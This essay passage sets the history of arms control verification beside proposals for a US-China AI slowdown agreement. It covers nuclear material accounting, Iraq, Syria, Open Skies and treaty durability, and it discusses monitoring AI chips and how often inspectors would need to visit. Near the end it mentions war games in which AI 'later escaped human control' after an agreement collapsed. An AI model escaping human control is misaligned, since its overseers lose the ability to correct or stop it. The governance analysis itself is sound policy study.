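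New START shows that openness can be harder to keep up than limits. The treaty's transparency measures ended three years before its limits did, because one side could withdraw them to punish the other over a separate dispute.

### Accounting for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian uranium and plutonium into bombs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, these countries declare all their nuclear material, and inspectors audit it much as accountants audit a warehouse. For each plant and period, they calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

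MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the physical inventory at the end.

A plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel might begin the year with 200 kg of plutonium, gain 800 kg and ship 750 kg. It should then have 250 kg left. If inspectors measure 244 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for.

Plutonium can appear to be missing when none has been stolen, because some of it sticks to pipes and nobody can measure the contents of a large tank exactly. By the IAEA's standards, the typical error at such a plant is about 1% of the plutonium passing through it, or 8 kg in this example, which is also the amount the agency considers enough for a bomb. If inspectors want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have to ignore any shortfall below about 13 kg. They would then have only a 26% chance of noticing a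 theft of 8 kg from the accounts.

The same percentage error in measurement leaves more plutonium unaccounted for at a larger plant. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to extract about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and 1% of that would be enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore use cameras, seals and more frequent measurements as well as the annual accounts.

### Iraq's undeclared programme and the Additional Protocol

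No accounting method can find material or equipment that a country has not declared. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found its declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was building machines to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. The agency could in principle ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but its inspectors went where Iraq had declared material or equipment.

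Inspectors discovered Iraq's uranium enrichment programme only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere. That June, a team photographed trucks carrying large parts of the enrichment machines away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired over the inspectors' heads.

In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to look for traces of uranium or plutonium. The host country may keep commercial secrets out of view if the inspectors can still answer their question. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but a country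 that wants to hide something can refuse it.

In 2002 an opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear facilities, which inspectors had not found. Iran later signed the protocol but never ratified it. Under the nuclear deal of 2015, Iran limited its enrichment, applied the protocol and admitted inspectors to its main sites every day, and in return other countries lifted sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, but President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018. Wasil and colleagues list his administration's complaints, which were mainly about things the deal did not cover, such as Iran's missiles and its part in regional conflicts. Iran then began to break the limits, and in 2021 it stopped applying the protocol. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants.

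The inspectors did their job well, but the deal failed because the other side no longer liked its terms. This is a serious problem for the view that AI rivals mainly need better verification.

### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and bans chemical weapons altogether. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched member states destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. The inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants to check that nobody is making weapons there.

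A country that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection almost anywhere in the other's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice, and the accused country cannot refuse. This is formally one of the strongest powers in arms control, but no member has ever used it. A government that demanded an inspection would have to reveal what it suspected, would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and could expect a demand in return.

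Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by the middle of 2014 other countries had shipped them all out for destruction. But Syria had not declared everything. Inspectors found traces of chemicals that did not fit its account, and it changed its declaration repeatedly. Its forces attacked towns with chlorine from 2014 and with sarin in 2017. OPCW investigators established who was responsible, but the organisation's punishment, in 2021, was to suspend Syria's voting rights. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that the programme might have used more than 100 sites beyond those Syria had declared.

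Inspections in Syria partly succeeded. They removed most of a large arsenal from a country at war and showed that Syria's declaration of its weapons was false. They did not find the remaining weapons in time to protect anyone.

### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspections, so the Soviet Union could sign it in 1972 and build up its germ weapons for almost two decades. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise until after the Soviet Union broke up. Western governments learned how large the programme was when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

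His evidence led to an exchange of visits. In January 1991 British and American experts toured four Soviet institutes and saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine research. Ken Alibek, who had never believed that the United States had ended its own programme, visited the United States that December with a Soviet delegation. He found disused buildings at the old weapons plant in Arkansas and concluded that the programme had ended more than twenty years earlier.

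This is one of the best examples of openness correcting a false fear, though it came very late and did not persuade everyone. According to Alibek, his superiors wanted a report that the Americans were still making weapons, regardless of what the delegation had seen.

Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001. Wasil and colleagues note that it did so partly because it feared inspections would expose companies' proprietary information. The convention remains in force without any way to check compliance.

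### Open Skies, or transparency without limits

The Open Skies Treaty is the closest precedent for AI proposals in which rivals promise only to show each other their work. It let its 34 members fly unarmed planes over one another's territory and take photographs, but it did not limit any weapons.

President Eisenhower first proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, an idea known as Open Skies. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed it as spying. The United States, Russia and many European countries signed an Open Skies treaty in 1992, and flights under it began in 2002. A country gave 72 hours' notice before its plane arrived, and officials from the host country travelled on board. The treaty limited the cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, so the pictures were clear enough to tell a tank from a truck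 but showed little about what either could do. Any member could obtain a copy of the pictures. By 2020 members had made more than 1,500 flights.

The Open Skies treaty mattered more to smaller countries without satellites than to the United States, whose satellites already took better pictures. But the United States could show Open Skies photographs to allies and the public without revealing what its satellites could do. AI companies and governments with secret evidence about a rival face a similar difficulty, so a shared source that everyone can quote would be of some use even to the best informed.

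There is little sign that flights under the Open Skies Treaty made anyone behave better. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 while the treaty was in force. It also restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, and near two regions it had taken from Georgia's control. The United States gave these restrictions as its main reason for leaving in November 2020, and Russia left in December 2021. The other members still fly over one another, but they are mostly allies with little to fear from each other.

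A country that restricts flights over one region breaks a promise to be open, but the restriction doesn't show whether the country is hiding anything dangerous. Without a limit to enforce, the other members could not say how much the missing pictures mattered, so they had to accept the restriction or leave. An AI agreement that required only openness would probably have the same problem when a company closed part of its research to outsiders.

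### The joint experiment of 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate did not approve it for sixteen years. One reason was that the two governments disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Soviets preferred to record the ground's vibrations from far away. The Reagan administration wanted to lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushed the cable.

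The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how to verify their treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, so in 1988 they tried both proposed methods, measuring the shock wave close to the explosion and measuring seismic waves from far away. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. Washington had accused Moscow several times of exceeding the limit, but the experiment supported seismologists who thought American analysts had overestimated Soviet tests because the hard rock in Kazakhstan carries vibrations better than the rock in Nevada. In June 1990 the two sides signed new verification rules that used both methods, and the treaty took effect that December.

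Private scientists had helped make this possible. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismometers near the test site in Kazakhstan. This got the Soviet government used to foreign monitoring before it had to accept officials from abroad.

AI researchers could copy the 1988 experiment quite closely. American and Chinese engineers could each set up a small group of chips, run an agreed mixture of permitted and forbidden work on it, and let the other side try to tell which was which. They could use old models and public algorithms, so neither side would have to reveal anything valuable. Harack argues that such research would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. The 1988 experiment took about nine months to arrange, but the two governments needed almost two more years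 to agree on rules, even though they already had a limit to apply them to.

### Chips and knowledge

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that arms control is the wrong model for AI. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over chips, factories and talent, rather than a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It also suspects that China wants others to slow down while China speeds up.

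Inspectors can count AI chips, which are even easier to audit than plutonium because some plutonium can get stuck in a plant's pipes. The history of nuclear accounting suggests that the trouble would come from undeclared chips, as it came from undeclared nuclear work in Iraq.

The institute's argument about knowledge is stronger. When the United States crushed a Pershing missile, it had one fewer and would have needed a factory to replace it, but an algorithm can't be destroyed that way. The chemical and biological treaties show how much this matters. A militarily useful amount of nerve agent takes tonnes of ingredients, so inspectors can compare tanks and delivery records with what a plant is supposed to make. A germ weapon, however, can start from a single vial, and the strain in it may be a company's most valuable secret. Limits on training runs are more like the chemical treaty, and limits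 on algorithmic research are more like the biological one, so an AI agreement would be wise to rely on compute as much as it can.

Arms inspectors also seldom had to see what their hosts most wanted to protect. They counted warheads that were kept under covers and measured missile containers from outside the factory. An AI inspector could check the size of a training run in a similar way, but couldn't tell safety research from capabilities research that way.

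### Private companies

Most arms inspections took place at military bases and weapons factories, where governments could order people to cooperate. Frontier AI belongs mainly to companies that compete with one another and sell to the public. But inspectors have monitored private companies before. The Soviet inspectors in Utah watched the gates of Hercules, a private contractor, and the OPCW normally inspects more than 200 commercial chemical plants a year.

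American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped design its inspections. They did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, and the treaty restricted trade in some chemicals with countries that didn't join. American drug companies were much more hostile to the inspections proposed for the Biological Weapons Convention, which threatened secrets more central to their business. AI companies are more like the drug companies in this respect. AI companies would be easier to persuade if inspectors worked for an international body, as chemical weapons inspectors do, and if companies that refused inspection lost access to chips or customers.

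### Equal arsenals and a moving lead

New START gave the United States and Russia the same limits because they had roughly the same number of long-range weapons and neither expected to get far ahead. Each could also destroy the other many times over, so a few dozen hidden warheads would have changed little. Both could therefore tolerate imperfect verification. An AI agreement would have to survive large changes in who was ahead, and a small violation could matter much more if it allowed one side's AI to start improving itself.

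A country may accept an unequal arms deal if it removes the weapon that country fears most. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. It agreed to this because Gorbachev wanted better relations and a smaller military budget, and because Soviet leaders particularly feared American missiles that could reach their territory from Germany within minutes.

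The record with China is much thinner than with Russia. China accepts chemical weapons inspections and some IAEA inspections of civilian sites, but it has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear weapons or let American inspectors into its missile bases. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports that the Trump administration considers further arms control "impossible" without China, whose arsenal could exceed 1,000 warheads by 2035. China has long answered that the United States and Russia should reduce their larger arsenals first.

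Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, is more hopeful. She told the US Senate that new negotiations could limit both a Russian build-up and "a Chinese rush to parity", and pointed to fifty years of evidence that diplomacy can control nuclear weapons (Gottemoeller 2025). But nearly all that evidence comes from talks with Moscow. An AI deal would need a kind of access that Beijing has refused for its nuclear forces, where it is behind, as it is in AI.

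### How much warning inspectors need

Slow detection was tolerable in arms control because the weapons took so long to build. The Soviet Union began building a radar station near Krasnoyarsk around 1979, in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. American satellites did not spot it until 1983, and the Soviets did not admit that it was illegal until 1989, after which they took it down. The United States could safely spend those six years disputing it because one unfinished radar could not have decided a war.

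The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of nuclear material sooner when a country could turn it into a bomb faster. Its goal is about a month for separated plutonium, which could be in a bomb within weeks, and a year for natural uranium, which would take much more work to weaponize.

AI inspections would need a schedule closer to the one for plutonium, and perhaps a faster one. Kokotajlo, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, worries that if auditors visited monthly, a company could wait for them to leave and then race until they came back. If he is right, the permanent watch at Votkinsk is a better model than New START's 18 visits a year. Inspectors would also have to report to someone able to act at once. The IAEA can only pass its findings to its board and the UN Security Council, where any permanent member, including the United States and China, can block a response.

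### The odds of lasting ten years

Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI Futures Project puts the chance of its own agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. That equals about 6.3% a year if the risk is constant. The agreement in *Plan A* has to last about eleven years, from 2029 to 2040, and at that rate its chance of failing would be 51%.

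Eight past agreements offer a rough comparison. They include the missile defence treaty that the Soviet Union broke by building the Krasnoyarsk radar, and a 1994 deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring.

| Agreement | Took effect | First serious breach or loss | Years until then | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence treaty | 1972 | Soviet Union starts the illegal radar, about 1979 | 7 | United States left in 2002 |
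| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Soviet programme never stopped | 0 | Still in force, without inspections |
| INF Treaty | 1988 | Russia tests a banned missile, late 2000s | About 20 | United States left in 2019 |
| North Korea freeze | 1994 | Collapses after the US accuses North Korea of secret enrichment, 2002 | 8 | North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Syria uses chemical weapons as a member, 2014 | 17 | Still in force |
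| Open Skies | 2002 | United States leaves, 2020 | 18 | Continues without the US and Russia |
| New START | 2011 | Inspections stop and never resume, 2020 | 9 | Expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016 | United States leaves, 2018 | 2 | Collapsed |

Five of the eight agreements (63%) suffered a serious breach or loss within ten years. By a stricter test, only two (25%), the Iran and North Korea deals, had openly collapsed by then. The project's 48% falls between these figures, so it is a sensible starting point. But eight cases are very few, and several are open to argument. For instance, New START's inspections stopped because of a pandemic, and the Chemical Weapons Convention may have had undiscovered violations in its first decade.

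The more recent record is worse. Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, observes that over the past 20 years the United States and Russia have both ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of arms control treaties. American presidents left the missile defence treaty, the Iran deal, the INF Treaty and Open Skies without a vote in Congress. An AI agreement that began in 2029 would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Kokotajlo recalls roughly two AI Futures Project war games that started with an agreement, in which a new American administration abandoned the slowdown and AI later escaped human control. So few games prove little, but a new administration did abandon the Iran deal.

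*Plan A* would also require much more than any of these treaties did. It covers an entire industry, needs a record of nearly all the world's AI chips, and leaves the two governments to argue about each new capability as it appears. Friedman points out that monitoring can detect violations but doesn't give a country a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. But both countries might be far more frightened of AI than they were of a radar station, and each could see more of the other's work than arms inspectors did. On balance, 48% looks somewhat optimistic for *Plan A*, and about 60% would fit the record better. A narrower deal, such as a cap on training runs at declared data centres, might well do better than 48%. Friedman would start with limited obligations of this kind, along with withdrawal periods and national laws that could survive a change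 of leader.

The AI Futures Project uses the same doubts to argue against an indefinite shutdown. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) quotes its view that even a well-run shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race. Kokotajlo says he would lean towards a shutdown if he thought such deals could last for decades. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander cites New START and the Iran deal as reasons to finish, within a decade or two, the work that needs an agreement.

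A broken AI agreement could also leave the world in more danger than a broken missile treaty. After the INF Treaty ended, Russia and the United States had to build new missiles before they could deploy many of them. If an AI agreement let companies keep building data centres, Kokotajlo expects that they would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. *Plan A* would therefore make each country able to destroy the other's new data centres. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, doubted that a government would destroy them if it expected to lose its own in return, and Kokotajlo accepted that leaders might be "too chicken" if they thought the danger was small. Friedman fears instead that a false alarm could lead one side to strike first.

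Rodriguez also raised an alternative from the AI researcher Tom Davidson, which would stop compute growth during the agreement but let algorithms improve. If the deal then failed, the race would restart more slowly because the companies would need years to build more data centres. Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable variant but preferred his own, because a government that can switch off a data centre still can't make people forget an algorithm.
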